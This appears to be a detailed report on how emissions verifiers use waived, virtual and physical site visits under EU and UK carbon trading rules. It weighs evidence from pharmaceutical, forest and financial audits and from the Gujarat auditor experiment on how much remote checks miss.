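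Some platforms were due for their compulsory three-yearly visit in 2020. OPRED would consider waiving it if the operator could show that the visit would put people at additional risk or could not go ahead as arranged. The operator also had to submit a risk assessment in which its verifier confirmed that the risk of missing an error was acceptable and described the steps it would take to reduce that risk, including any proposed virtual visit.

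Under a strict reading, the AVR did not allow such waivers. A verifier cannot skip a third visit in a row, even to a remote site, and the platforms due for a visit had reached that limit. OPRED used the waiver because no other legal provision fit better, and added its own conditions. A virtual visit was only one possible substitute, so a verifier could in principle have approved a platform's report without seeing the platform, even on video.

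### The emergency test in Article 34a

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2020/2084* (2020) added virtual visits to the AVR as Article 34a. The Commission adopted the regulation on 14 December 2020, and it applied from 1 January 2021, three months before the reports for 2020 were due. One recital links the changes to the fourth trading period, which covers emissions from 2021 onwards. But according to Hissnauer, accreditation bodies planned to assess how verifiers handled virtual visits for the 2020 reports.

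The same regulation introduced rules for verifying annual activity level reports. Many plants therefore had a second report that normally required a site visit, just when travel was difficult. Article 34a covers both types of report.

A verifier can use Article 34a only if "serious, extraordinary and unforeseeable circumstances" outside the operator's control prevent a physical visit even after all reasonable efforts to overcome them. This is stricter than OPRED's test, which could be met by showing additional risk to personnel.

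Suppose a glassworks expects its verifier in January 2021, but the government has barred outside visitors from entering factories. If the ban ends in February, the verifier can come then and still meet the March deadline. If the government has banned only travel between regions, the verifier may be able to send an auditor who lives nearby. A glassworks that chose to keep visitors out would have a weaker case for a virtual visit than one obeying a ban, because it could have let the verifier in.

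Article 34a does not specify how long an emergency remains unforeseeable, so each authority had to judge this for itself. The pandemic was harder to call unforeseeable in its third year than in its first months. By late 2022, a verifier could foresee that restrictions might return in winter and could plan an early visit.

Emergencies other than pandemics can also qualify. *European emissions trading*, a November 2023 notice from Germany's emissions trading authority (DEHSt), lists war, terrorism, and natural or man-made disasters as examples. The emergency can be local, such as an accident that closes a single plant to outsiders.

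Unlike the rules on waivers, Article 34a has no list of eligible plants. Any plant, from a dairy with one gas boiler to a refinery with hundreds of meters, can qualify if the verifier's risk analysis supports a virtual visit. Accreditation bodies wanted to exclude plants that a verifier was checking for the first time, but the article does not exclude them.

| | Waiver | Virtual visit, individual approval | Virtual visit, group authorisation |
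|---|---|---|---|
| Reason | A verifier can check the plant's data remotely, and the plant meets a listed condition | An emergency prevents the physical visit | A health emergency affects many operators and requires immediate action |
| Eligible plants | Mainly simple, unmanned or remote ones | Any type | Any type |
| When the authority examines the case | Before it approves the waiver; no approval needed for low emissions | Before it approves the virtual visit, even for low emissions | When it assesses the emissions report |
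| Next physical visit | For at least every third emissions report | Without undue delay | Without undue delay |

A verifier can skip the visit to a plant with low emissions without asking the authority if the plant meets the conditions for a waiver. If it doesn't meet them and an emergency prevents travel, the verifier needs approval for a virtual visit, even though the verifier would see more of the plant that way than under a waiver.

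### The operator's application

As with a waiver, the verifier makes the decision and the operator applies to the competent authority for approval. According to the European Commission, the application must contain four elements:

1. Evidence that the emergency makes a physical visit impossible.
2. Information on how the verifier will carry out the virtual visit.
3. The outcome of the verifier's risk analysis.
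4. Evidence of the measures the verifier has taken to reduce the risk of a wrong opinion to an acceptable level.

The authority must take all four into account. In Germany, the verifier fills in the form and the operator submits it online.

The glassworks could attach the government's order as evidence of the emergency. For the second element, the verifier might propose a live video tour of the furnace and gas meters, followed by a session in which staff share the control system's screen. In its risk analysis, the verifier might identify soda ash as the main concern, because this raw material releases carbon dioxide in the furnace and the operator weighs it on its own scales. As an additional measure, the verifier could ask the supplier directly for a list of deliveries and compare it with the operator's records.

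The fourth element is probably the hardest to satisfy. The verifier must still give an opinion with reasonable assurance, and so has to make up for a less thorough look at the plant by testing more evidence of other kinds.

This can work well for checking reported figures. The supplier's list may be better evidence of soda ash use than a glance at the scales. This approach is less effective for finding omissions, such as the hired diesel generator described earlier.

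The pandemic also made comparisons with the previous year's emissions less useful to verifiers. Many plants cut production in 2020, so a sudden fall in emissions had an obvious explanation. Part of the fall could have come from a faulty meter or a fuel left out of the report, and gone unnoticed. Comparing emissions with production was still useful, but a plant running well below capacity often uses more fuel per tonne of product, which makes its expected emissions less certain.

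### Authorising many virtual visits at once

Approving virtual visits individually works better after a fire at one plant than during a national lockdown. The EU ETS covered 8,757 plants and 371 aircraft operators in 2021, according to the European Commission's *Functioning of the European carbon market in 2021* (2022). A lockdown could stop visits to most of a country's plants in the weeks before the reporting deadline, leaving the authority to process hundreds of applications at once.

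Paragraph 4 of Article 34a therefore lets an authority authorise virtual visits without approving each one if similar circumstances affect many operators and "legally imposed national health reasons" require immediate action. Each operator must still tell the authority about its verifier's decision to visit virtually and supply the same four elements. The authority reviews these when it assesses the emissions report, and informs the national accreditation body of the outcome.

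Group authorisation saves time, but the authority can't object to a virtual visit before it happens. Suppose the verifier of the glassworks planned only a half-hour telephone call. An authority that approved visits individually could refuse and demand a proper video tour, but under group authorisation it might not learn of the call until the verifier had approved the report. If it then concluded that the verifier had departed from the AVR, it would have to estimate the plant's emissions itself.

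It is unclear how closely authorities reviewed these cases. In 2021, they checked nearly all plants' emissions reports for completeness and internal consistency, according to the European Commission. But Sweden analysed only 3% of its reports in detail, Bulgaria 8% and Belgium 11%. Article 34a requires the authority to review every virtual visit made under a group authorisation, and these percentages do not show whether authorities did so.

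Paragraph 4 has been restricted to health emergencies from the start. Its wording is the same in the January 2021 and January 2025 consolidated texts on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, so the Commission's 2024 revision of the AVR did not narrow it. If a flood cut off 60 plants, their operators could apply for virtual visits, but the authority would have to decide on each application separately. Even a regional disease outbreak might not qualify for group authorisation, because the paragraph refers to national health reasons.

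### The physical visit that must follow

Under Article 34a, the verifier may approve the report on the basis of a virtual visit, but a physical visit must follow "without undue delay". This requirement also applies under a group authorisation, which removes only the need for individual approval.

The article sets no deadline for this visit, and verifiers may have struggled to find time for it. National accreditation bodies in the EU ETS countries had accredited 106 verifiers for industrial plants in 2021, or one for every 83 plants on average. Once restrictions eased, these firms had to make the postponed visits as well as visits for the next year's reports.

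A late visit can still reveal permanent faults, such as a badly installed meter. But a verifier who visited the glassworks in July 2021, more than six months after the 2020 reporting year ended, would have been too late to see equipment hired for only part of 2020.

Article 34a also does not specify what should happen if the later visit uncovers an error in a report that has already passed verification. The verifier would at least know about the problem when it checked the next report.

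### The return to physical visits

OPRED ended its exception on 5 August 2021. By then the UK had its own emissions trading scheme, and OPRED's *United Kingdom Emissions Trading Scheme (UK ETS) offshore site visits by verifiers* (2021) told operators that the pre-pandemic obligations applied again. Because of the earlier restrictions and verifiers' limited capacity, OPRED spread the visits over two years, with every offshore installation needing one for either its 2021 or its 2022 report.

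An operator that chose 2022 had to request a waiver for 2021 by 29 October and support the request with its verifier's risk assessment. OPRED did not offer this choice to new installations, which needed a visit in their first calendar year of operation. Installations giving up their permits also needed a visit.

Some platforms could therefore have gone much longer than usual without a visit. If a verifier last visited a platform for its 2017 report, it could skip the visits for 2018 and 2019 but had to visit for 2020. If OPRED waived that visit and the operator then chose 2022 for the next one, the verifier could have approved four reports in a row without going to the platform, when the normal limit is two.

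Germany allowed virtual visits without individual approval for longer. DEHSt's November 2023 notice said that the pandemic had eased, so the conditions for allowing this no longer applied, and virtual visits would need its approval from the fourth quarter of 2023, about when verifiers normally start work on that year's reports. Until then, verifiers could use the simpler procedure, including for the 2022 reports due in March 2023, three years after the first lockdown.

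German verifiers did not necessarily avoid plants for three years. For each virtual visit, the operator still had to supply evidence that an emergency made a physical one impossible, and a physical visit had to follow. DEHSt did not say in its notice how often verifiers used the procedure in its last year, which matters more than when it ended.

### The missing count of virtual visits

The European Commission's tables on verification in 2021 do not include the number of virtual visits, either for the EU ETS as a whole or by country. They show that six countries received a total of 28 complaints about verifiers, 16 of them in Spain. Authorities also rejected 56 verified emissions reports from plants, about 0.6% of the total.

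These figures can't show whether virtual visits were less reliable, because the Commission does not separate reports verified after a virtual visit from the rest. Even if it did, comparing rejections would leave out the most important failures, in which a verifier missed something on video, such as a generator, and the authority then accepted the report.

National accreditation bodies may have better data. Hissnauer listed prerequisites for using virtual visits, and one was that verifiers had to notify these bodies of planned and completed virtual visits, as part of the information they already send them. If verifiers complied, each body could count the virtual visits made by the firms it supervises.

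On-site inspections by the authorities could have made up for some of the missing visits, but only 17 of 30 countries reported inspecting plants in 2021. In the other 13, including Germany, the verifier's follow-up visit may have been the only time anyone responsible for checking the emissions report saw the plant in person.

### New reporting duties since 2024

In May 2024, the European Commission amended the AVR again, saying that experience had shown the need to clarify when and why verifiers make virtual visits. The verification report must now state the date of any virtual visit, the reason for it, the date the authority approved it (if approval was necessary), and the date of the last physical visit.

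The last of these dates lets an authority check whether the physical visit followed without undue delay. If a report for 2025 shows a virtual visit in January 2026 and the last physical visit in 2022, the authority can ask why no verifier has been to the plant since. Before the amendment, the AVR required the verification report to include the dates of site visits and the reasons for any waivers, but did not specifically require it to identify virtual visits.

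The amendment changed only the title of Article 34a. It also added a separate article that lets verifiers of airlines make virtual visits when there is no emergency. The European Commission amended the AVR again in June 2025, and its stated reasons for the changes don't mention a plan to end emergency virtual visits at industrial plants.

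## How a virtual site visit works and how much it finds

On a virtual site visit, an employee of the plant's operator carries a phone or tablet through the plant while the verifier watches remotely and gives directions. The verifier can interview staff and look at the meters and the control system's screens, but sees only what the employee's camera shows. Article 34a allows this in an emergency if the verifier keeps the risk of a wrong opinion acceptably low. That risk depends on how many errors the verifier misses on video that it would have found at the plant.

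### Preparing the visit

Hissnauer, speaking for the accreditation bodies in November 2020, expected each verifier to have its own procedure for virtual visits, covering video software, remote access to data and data protection. The verifier also had to train its auditors. For each plant, it had to analyse the risks and approve a justification for visiting virtually. The audit plan had to include the schedule, the people the verifier would talk to and the random samples it would check.

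Drug regulators have published more practical detail, because many inspected factories by video during the pandemic. *Remote Inspections* (Hantzinikolas, 2023) describes the steps at Australia's medicines regulator. Inspectors first decide whether a remote inspection is suitable, based on the risks of the manufacturing process, the company's record and whether its technology is good enough. They agree on the method with the company and ask for documents, which the company uploads before the live session.

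The European Directorate for the Quality of Medicines & HealthCare (EDQM), which inspects makers of drug ingredients, began piloting live video inspections in September 2020. *EDQM's Experience with Real-Time GMP Remote Inspections*, a trade summary of the pilot, reports that they took more preparation than visits in person. (GMP is good manufacturing practice, the quality rules for drug factories.) Inspectors and companies needed calls beforehand, connection tests and a backup plan in case the link failed. Some areas of a factory contain flammable vapour that an ordinary phone could ignite, so filming there requires a phone built for explosive atmospheres, like those already used in refineries.

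At the glassworks from the previous section, the operator might test the connection by walking the planned route with the phone a few days before the visit. If the signal drops in the basement, where the gas meter is, it still has time to install a wireless repeater.

### The video tour

The verifier should direct the tour. At the glassworks, it might ask the technician to start where the gas pipe enters the site, follow the pipe to the furnace and hold the camera still at each meter's serial number. It can also ask the technician to do things that are not in the plan, such as open a door or turn around slowly in the yard. The technician can't prepare for these requests, which makes it harder to hide something from the camera.

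Massachusetts OTA, a state office that helps companies reduce their use of toxic chemicals, tells tour guides to hold the phone sideways, move it slowly to avoid blur and wear a wired headset. It also tells them to use the phone's rear camera so they can see what they are showing.

The Australian regulator also accepts photographs and videos that the company recorded in advance. These can show a meter's serial number just as well as live video can, but they are much weaker evidence that nothing is missing, because the company chose what to film.

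### Records, interviews and follow-up

For the data checks, an employee shares the screen of the control system. The verifier might pick a day in March, ask for that day's gas readings and compare them with the operator's spreadsheet. Watching the employee open the original record is better than receiving an exported file, which someone could have edited.

This works only for records that are on a computer. *Conduct of remote inspections*, which includes regulators' experience of inspecting laboratories, describes instruments with no network connection and logbooks that staff had to scan first. Inspectors also needed access to many separate systems. According to the article, a remote inspection takes slightly longer in total than a visit in person, because requesting documents and clarifying answers takes more time.

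The verifier can interview the clerk and the technician by video, but it can't tell whether a manager is sitting off camera. It also misses most chance conversations with workers who are not on the schedule.

The verifier needs to record what it saw and when, where the connection failed and what it could not see, because the independent reviewer has to judge the evidence from this record. Massachusetts OTA asks companies to email photographs and documents before the visit ends, and a verifier could do the same so that it still has time to ask about them. The verifier then adds anything it could not see to the plan for the physical visit that must follow.

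After a successful remote inspection, drug regulators in the pilot issued a certificate and noted on it that the inspection was a "distant assessment", as EDQM explains. Anyone relying on the certificate could see that no inspector had been to the factory.

### What the accreditation bodies expected

The accreditation bodies saw some advantages in virtual visits. The verifier doesn't have to travel between sites or make the safety preparations needed to enter a plant. Hissnauer also expected everyone to pay closer attention, provided they had agreed on an audit plan. The operator has to work harder because it must demonstrate that its system follows the monitoring plan, whereas on a physical visit the verifier can walk over to a meter and look.

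Their list of difficulties was longer. Some evidence exists only on paper at the site. Staff may be unavailable, the connection may be poor, and the camera may not reach the measuring equipment. Some plants restrict electronic devices for safety or data protection, which can rule out filming the areas the verifier most needs to see.

Hissnauer doubted that a verifier could properly inspect a plant's boundaries or sampling by video, especially where heat and materials flow between plants. The data from a central control room was also hard to check because there is so much of it. Hissnauer wanted these checks planned for the on-site visit.

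The accreditation bodies' wish to exclude plants that are new to the verifier from virtual visits makes practical sense. A verifier that has walked round the glassworks before can compare what it sees on screen with what it remembers, and may notice that the technician has skipped a building that a new verifier wouldn't know about.

The accreditation bodies concluded that virtual visits would be equivalent to physical ones at simple plants if the verifier was experienced. Many such plants could already qualify for a waiver of the visit because they burn one fuel that a supplier measures, so the bodies expected virtual visits to work best where visits mattered least.

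These were only expectations, but drug regulators with more experience of remote inspection reached similar views. Hantzinikolas reports feedback from several countries that regulators would not use remote inspections for a first inspection, for a factory with a poor record or to investigate a suspected problem. EDQM does not use them for processes that must stay sterile. A review by international regulators, summarised in EMA's *International regulators’ reflections on remote approaches to GCP and GMP regulatory oversight*, found them useful but unable to replace on-site inspections fully. (EMA is the European Medicines Agency.)

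Users of certification audits, which check companies against management standards, viewed remote audits more favourably. *Survey supports continued use of remote option for audits* (Food Safety News, 2021) reports that 60% of respondents preferred a mix of remote and on-site work once restrictions ended, and 19% preferred fully remote audits. These preferences are poor evidence of how much an audit finds, since a company may like remote audits because they find less.

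### Forest and farm audits

No study appears to have compared error rates after virtual and physical visits in the EU ETS. Article 34a requires a physical visit to the same plant after each virtual one, so verifiers could have recorded what they found in person but had missed remotely. The best available evidence comes from other kinds of inspection.

The largest comparison is by Preferred by Nature, a non-profit that audits forests, farms and companies that handle their products. It analysed more than 20,000 audits conducted from 2018 to 2022 under Forest Stewardship Council and Rainforest Alliance standards. On average, on-site audits found more non-conformities (breaches of a standard) than remote audits in each of the environmental, social and management-system categories, by a factor of up to four.

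The method may not be the only cause of the difference. Nordic ESG Lab analysed records from the same organisation and notes that the organisation's remote audits during the pandemic focused on the procedural parts of the standards. An auditor who checks fewer requirements will usually find fewer breaches. The lab also found that audits of forests and farms led to many more non-conformities than chain of custody audits, which check how companies keep certified products separate from others.

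The mix of audits alone could make on-site audits seem about twice as effective as remote ones. Suppose a forest audit finds four breaches on average and a chain-of-custody audit finds one, whether it is done on site or remotely. If forest audits make up 80% of on-site audits but only 20% of remote ones, on-site audits will average 3.4 breaches and remote ones 1.6.

The summary of Preferred by Nature's study does not give the mix of audits or indicate whether the analysis adjusted for it, so the factor of four is best treated as an upper limit, though some real difference is likely. In Preferred by Nature's interviews about remote auditing, one practitioner said that auditors on site compare warehouse stock with the logbook, which is hard to do by video. The verifier of the glassworks would have the same problem with a heap of soda ash.

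### Drug factories

Evidence from drug manufacturing seems to point the other way. Pharmaceutical Technology's *GMP/GDP Inspections* (2021) reports that EFPIA, the European drug industry's trade association, surveyed 25 global and eight local companies. The companies reported 1,106 inspections in 2020, down from 1,733 in 2019. More than 90% of them saw no change in the number or type of problems inspectors noted.

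However, more than 80% of domestic inspections in 2020 still took place at least partly on site, so this result is only partly about remote inspection. The respondents were the inspected companies, which have an interest in fewer visits, and the survey did not count findings separately for each method.

Foreign inspections are a better test because fewer than 25% of them involved anyone on site, compared with more than 80% in earlier years. About 7% of foreign inspections led to follow-up action by the regulator that did not interrupt supply, compared with 11% of domestic inspections. Remote inspectors may have found less, but the two groups of inspections involved different factories and regulators, so the gap could have other causes.

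The type of problem found may matter more than the number. Some companies in the survey noticed a shift towards findings about documentation and quality systems, as one would expect when inspectors mostly see documents. Similarly, documentation appears on Hantzinikolas's lists of common deficiencies for remote inspections but not on the lists for on-site ones.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued fewer citations for data integrity in the 2021 fiscal year, when it often replaced on-site inspections with records requests and product tests. These citations concern incomplete or unreliable records, for example when someone has deleted a failed test. *Remote inspections prompt drop in data integrity citations in FY2021*, from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, links the fall to the change of method. The FDA's warning letters to drug makers had already fallen,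 from 99 in 2019 to 81 in 2020, and then stayed level at 82.

One would expect these citations to fall if inspectors could no longer open the laboratory's own computers. But Hantzinikolas's lists for remote inspections also include data integrity, so inspectors in Australia did find such problems remotely. Neither source shows how many problems inspectors missed.

In the EDQM pilot, inspectors found both minor and major deficiencies by video, even though the factories had volunteered and had good records. The number that video missed is unknown here too, because nobody inspected the same factories in person at the same time.

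By 2025, drug regulators had largely returned to on-site inspections. EFPIA's *Annual Regulatory GMP/GDP Inspection Survey 2025 Data* (2026) describes these as the norm and remote inspections as a backup.

### Financial audits

Lockdowns also forced financial auditors to work remotely. Researchers can't observe the errors an auditor missed, so they use indirect measures of audit quality. One is how often companies later correct their published accounts. Another is "discretionary accruals", the part of reported profit that depends on managers' accounting choices and that a statistical model can't explain from the company's business. Large discretionary accruals can mean that the auditor let managers adjust the profit.

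In China, the COVID-19 outbreak of January 2020 came during the busiest part of the audit season. Wu's *Remote Auditing and Audit Quality* used a survey and archival data and found lower audit quality when auditors switched to remote work. The effect was stronger for auditors from outside the client's area and for those who had worked with the client for only a short time. This supports the accreditation bodies' wish to keep new verifiers out of virtual visits.

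CUHK Business School's *Is remote auditing the future of financial oversight?* describes a survey sent to 3,508 auditors, which received 2,275 usable responses. Respondents blamed most of the difficulties of remote auditing on communication and on collecting evidence, but they expected about 86% of audit work to be remote in future. One auditor put a firm's annual savings on travel at 70 million yuan, almost 16% of its revenue. Such savings give audit firms a strong reason to favour remote work, whatever its effect on quality. The study found that auditors could limit the damage by adjusting their procedures early, analysing more data and checking the reliability of digital evidence.

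Studies from the United States mostly found that audit quality fell during the pandemic. Gong, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Audit quality and COVID-19 restrictions*, used differences in when states issued stay-at-home orders and found that the audits disrupted by the orders were of lower quality, as measured by later corrections and discretionary accruals. *The Effectiveness and Efficiency of Auditors’ Remote Work during COVID-19* also found a decline in the first months of the pandemic. But Tang and Panagopoulos, in *Remote Work and Audit Quality*, compared audits before and after businesses had to close and found that quality seemed to improve.

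The studies may disagree partly because of how they measure audit quality. The pandemic changed companies' profits and forecasts as well as their audits, so an unusual accrual in 2020 might reflect a closed factory rather than a poor audit. Auditors were also adapting in a hurry, and a firm with practice in remote work might do better. On balance, the studies suggest that remote work made financial audits somewhat worse at first, but they don't give a figure that could be applied to a power plant. Financial auditors mostly examine records anyway, so remote work could reduce quality more for a verifier who has to find unlisted equipment.

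To settle the question, a study would have to apply both methods to the same sites. *Assessments of the quality systems of pharmaceutical distributors* tested remote audits of four drug distributors. Two of them had earlier on-site results, but the researchers could not compare the findings because the earlier auditors had used different forms. The paper proposes that two experts assess the same distributor in turn, and that researchers compare remote and on-site findings directly.

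### How a weaker visit changes the overall risk

The risk formula used earlier for the coal plant multiplies inherent, control and detection risk to get overall risk. Suppose a plant has an inherent risk of 0.5 and a control risk of 0.4, and the verifier accepts an overall risk of at most 0.05. Detection risk can then be no higher than 0.05 / (0.5 × 0.4) = 0.25, so the verifier can miss at most one in four of the material errors that get past the operator's own checks.

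Suppose a physical visit and the document checks together just meet this limit, and replacing the physical visit with a virtual one raises detection risk to 0.4. The overall risk becomes 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.08, so the verifier would be wrong in 8% of such cases instead of 5% and could not give reasonable assurance by its own standard.

If the factor of four from the forest and farm audits applied here, a virtual visit would find only about 19% of errors where a physical visit finds 75%. Detection risk would be 0.81 and the overall risk about 0.16. The true effect is probably smaller, for the reasons given above, but nobody has measured it for emissions.

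A virtual visit may be good enough at a simpler plant, such as a dairy with one gas boiler, even if the verifier finds less by video than in person. If inherent risk is 0.2 instead of 0.5, a detection risk of 0.4 gives an overall risk of only 0.032.

At the riskier plant, the verifier has to compensate with more testing. To bring detection risk from 0.4 back to 0.25, the extra tests must catch three-eighths of the errors that would otherwise go undetected. How hard this is depends on which errors the virtual visit misses.

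Suppose half of the possible errors are wrong figures and half are omissions, such as the hired diesel generator. On video, the verifier misses 25% of the wrong figures, as it would in person, but 55% of the omissions, which gives the average of 40%. If it then checks every invoice and meter reading, it finds all the wrong figures but still misses 55% of the omissions. Its average miss rate falls to 27.5% and the overall risk to 0.055, which is still not below the limit. To reduce the risk further, the verifier would need tests aimed at omissions, such as asking for electricity bills or a list of all hired equipment.

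### The Gujarat experiment

The formula assumes that a verifier who finds an error will report it. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows that this assumption can fail even when the rules require physical visits. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied 473 industrial plants, most of them textile factories, over two years. Auditors had to visit each plant for about a day in each of three seasons and measure its air and water pollution. As in the EU ETS, the plant chose and paid its auditor.

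Gujarat had safeguards similar to the EU's. Audit teams needed a certificate, which the regulator renewed every two years, and a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. An auditor caught filing inaccurate reports could lose its certificate.

To check the auditors' reports, the researchers sent engineers from independent colleges to measure the same pollutants at the same places, unannounced and usually within a few weeks. Under the normal system, auditors reported about 84% of readings within the legal limits, but the engineers found 56%. The gap was widest for particles in boiler smoke, where auditors reported 7% of plants over the limit and the engineers found 59%. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings for this pollutant fell just below the limit, but the engineers' readings did not cluster there.

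Some auditors may never have taken the readings, since plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost around 40,000. The experiment therefore can't show how many auditors measured the pollution correctly and then wrote down something else. Either way, requiring a visit did not produce honest reports.

For a random half of the plants, the researchers changed the auditors' incentives in four ways:

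- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so the plant could not choose a lenient one.
- They paid auditors a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
- The engineers re-measured a random 20% of the auditors' readings, and auditors knew that this could happen.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closest to the engineers' earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

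False reports that a reading was within the limit fell by about 80%. Some firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly at the plants with the new rules, so better firms taking the better-paid work does not fully explain the change. Plants under the new rules also cut their pollution.

The researchers introduced the changes together, so they can't tell how much each one contributed. They also caution that the results may not apply to other countries or sectors. European verifiers work under closer supervision, whereas Gujarat's regulator barely used the audits it received. But European verifiers have the same conflict of interest, and a virtual visit could make it worse by giving a lenient verifier an excuse for missing something.

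An authority could back-check virtual visits by sending its own inspectors, unannounced, to a random fifth of the plants soon afterward. Verifiers would then have a reason to look harder. The authority could also count the errors they had missed and replace the assumed detection risk of 0.4 with a measured one.

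## Which carbon schemes allow virtual visits today

Several carbon schemes now let verifiers visit virtually in ordinary years, though nobody has measured how many errors they miss on video. In 2026, verifiers can do this for airlines, ships and foreign plants whose goods enter the EU. Those plants fall under the EU's carbon border adjustment mechanism, which charges importers for the emissions from making goods such as steel and aluminium. Verifiers can still visit plants inside the EU virtually only in an emergency.

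The last column of the table gives the fewest physical visits a verifier could make over 12 annual reports if the client keeps the same verifier, nothing significant changes and no emergency occurs.

| Scheme | Where the "site" is | Virtual visit without an emergency? | Who approves virtual visits | Fewest physical visits in 12 reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU ETS, plants | The plant | No | The authority | 12, or 4 with waivers |
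| EU ETS, airlines | An office | Yes | Nobody, outside emergencies | 4, or none for small airlines with waivers |
| Second EU trading system, fuel suppliers | An office | No | The authority | 12, or 4 with waivers |
| EU ETS, ships | Usually an office | Yes | Nobody | 3 |
| Border mechanism, most plants | The plant | Yes | Nobody | 6 |
| Border mechanism, zero-emission power plants | The plant | Yes | Nobody | 2 |
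| UK scheme, plants | The plant | No | The regulator | 12, or 4 with waivers |
| UK scheme, airlines | An office | Yes | The regulator | Up to the regulator |

### Airlines

The European Commission added Article 34b to the AVR in 2024 because airlines process and record most of their data in automated systems, which verifiers can access remotely. A verifier can now visit an airline virtually if its risk analysis supports this and it can reach all the relevant data. It has to inform the airline, but nobody has to approve the decision. Outside emergencies, the verifier must still go in person if:

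- it has never verified the airline's report before;
- it made no physical visit for either of the two previous reports;
- the airline significantly changed its monitoring plan during the year; or
- the EU's allowance registry did not show the airline as compliant for the previous year, for example because it had surrendered too few allowances.

The last condition, which treats an airline's past conduct as a warning sign, has no equivalent in the rules on waivers for plants. It does not apply to small airlines whose reports come entirely from an approved tool.

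An airline that keeps the same verifier therefore normally gets a physical visit for at least every third report, the same limit that applies to waived visits at plants. But after an emergency virtual visit under Article 34a, the verifier would have to visit in person without undue delay.

The Commission wants national accreditation bodies to monitor how verifiers apply these conditions and how they perform on virtual visits. Since no authority reviews the decision to visit virtually in advance, this monitoring is the main check on verifiers that might choose a virtual visit to avoid travelling.

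The UK ETS Authority (2022), made up of the four governments that run the British scheme, settled its rule on virtual visits to airlines earlier, in time for the 2023 scheme year. Under *The Greenhouse Gas Emissions Trading Scheme Order 2020* (2020), as later amended, the verifier needs the airline's agreement and the regulator's approval to visit virtually. The airline normally has to apply by 28 February, about a month before the report is due. The regulator can approve the virtual visit on condition that a physical one follows by a certain date.

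Under the British rule, even a new verifier could visit by video if the regulator agreed, because the rule lists no cases that require an in-person visit. The rule excludes small airlines, presumably because their verifiers can already skip the visit.

The UK kept the emergency test for plants but has no equivalent of the EU's group authorisation, so in another lockdown regulators would have to decide on each plant separately. The Department for Transport's *MIN 669 (M+F) Amendment 1* announced that the UK scheme would extend to ships in July 2026. The extension has separate reporting rules.

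### Fuel suppliers

For fuel suppliers in the second EU trading system, as for airlines, "site" means the place where the company manages its data. The Commission chose this definition so that verifiers would not have to visit tank depots where other companies measure the fuel or where the supplier does not use the measurements in its report.

One might expect virtual visits to be routine here, as they are for airlines. But under Article 43x of the AVR, a verifier can visit a fuel supplier virtually only in an emergency. The European Commission instead made it easier to skip the visit altogether. Article 43w allows this for three groups of suppliers:

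- suppliers with low emissions;
- other small suppliers that sell only standard commercial fuels, use default values and count all of their fuel towards the system; and
- small or larger suppliers that already report the same fuels for energy taxes, measured by methods under national legal control, provided they also use default values and count all of the fuel.

The tax records protect against omissions, because a supplier that left a million litres of diesel out of its emissions report would also have to leave it out of its tax return or explain the difference.

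The rest of the test, in Article 43v, is much the same as for plants. One difference is that an application is approved automatically if the authority does not reply within two months.

As with plants, a verifier can't skip the visit the first time it checks a supplier's report. The first verified reports covered 2025 and were due by 30 April 2026, so every verifier was checking its clients' reports for the first time and had to visit every client, except in emergencies. Visits can be waived only from the 2026 reports onward.

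### Ships

Ships joined the EU ETS in 2024. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/2917* (2023) defines a shipping company's site in much the same way as an airline's. Under Article 18, as reproduced on Lexaris, an online collection of laws, the verifier chooses a location based on its risk analysis and on where the company keeps the "critical mass" of its data. The verifier may go aboard the ship if a visit on shore leaves too much risk of a material error.

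In practice, the location is often the company's main office. DNV, a verification firm, explains in *Site visit requirements under EU MRV and FuelEU Maritime*, a notice to its clients, that one visit to this office counts for the whole fleet, while a visit aboard a ship counts only for that ship. A company with many ships therefore has a strong reason to prefer the office.

For a ship's emissions report, the verifier can visit virtually if its risk analysis supports this and any one of four conditions holds:

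1. It understands the ship's monitoring and reporting systems well enough.
2. Those systems are simple enough not to require a physical visit.
3. It can obtain and assess all the necessary information remotely.
4. An emergency prevents a physical visit.

The condition that the verifier understand the ship's reporting system is easy to meet, because it could hardly verify the ship's report otherwise. So the verifier can more or less choose between a physical and a virtual visit, even for a ship it has never checked before. The main limit is that, outside emergencies, it can't visit virtually if nobody has made a physical visit in the three preceding reporting periods. The count starts with 2024, so a ship without a physical visit for 2024, 2025 or 2026 will need one for 2027. This limit doesn't apply to the company's combined report for its fleet.

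Verifiers could check ships remotely before the pandemic. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2016/2072* (2016) let a verifier assessing a ship's monitoring plan skip the visit if any one of the first three conditions above held. Since 2024, a verifier has needed all three conditions to skip the visit, while one is enough for a virtual visit. Virtual visits have therefore partly replaced having no visit. The Commission said it aimed to bring the rules for shipping, including those on site visits, closer to the rest of the EU ETS while allowing for the sector's "specific features".

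For emissions reports, verifiers can skip up to two visits in a row, though the authority has two months to object to each waiver. DNV recommends a physical visit to the company every third year and no visits in between, or four visits over 12 reports. A company that wanted as few physical visits as possible would need three physical and three virtual visits over the same period. DNV charges the same hourly rates for both kinds, so its recommended schedule may well be cheaper despite the extra travel. Virtual visits to shipping companies could therefore be less common than the rules allow.

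### The border mechanism

Under the border mechanism, a verifier checks a plant outside the EU if its operator wants importers to use the plant's actual emissions instead of default values. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2546* (European Commission, 2025) sets the rules for these checks, which cover emissions from 1 January 2026 onwards.

Under the EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM), the verifier must visit the plant in person in the first year unless an emergency prevents it. In later years, it can visit virtually if a verifier made a physical visit for the previous report, or skip the visit if there was a physical visit for each of the previous two reports. According to the European Commission's *Guidance on CBAM Verification and Accreditation for Verifiers and National Accreditation Bodies* (2026), a plant can't combine these two options. It can alternate between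 physical and virtual visits, or have two physical visits and then a year without any. Either way, it gets a physical visit for at least every second report. The first routine virtual visits are possible for the 2027 reports, and the first skipped visits for the 2028 reports.

The verifier must also know the plant well, judge that its complexity and risks don't require a physical visit, and be able to get all the information remotely. Unlike Article 32 of the AVR, the regulation does not limit these options to plants with particular fuels or meters. A large steelworks could qualify if the verifier considered its monitoring system simple enough.

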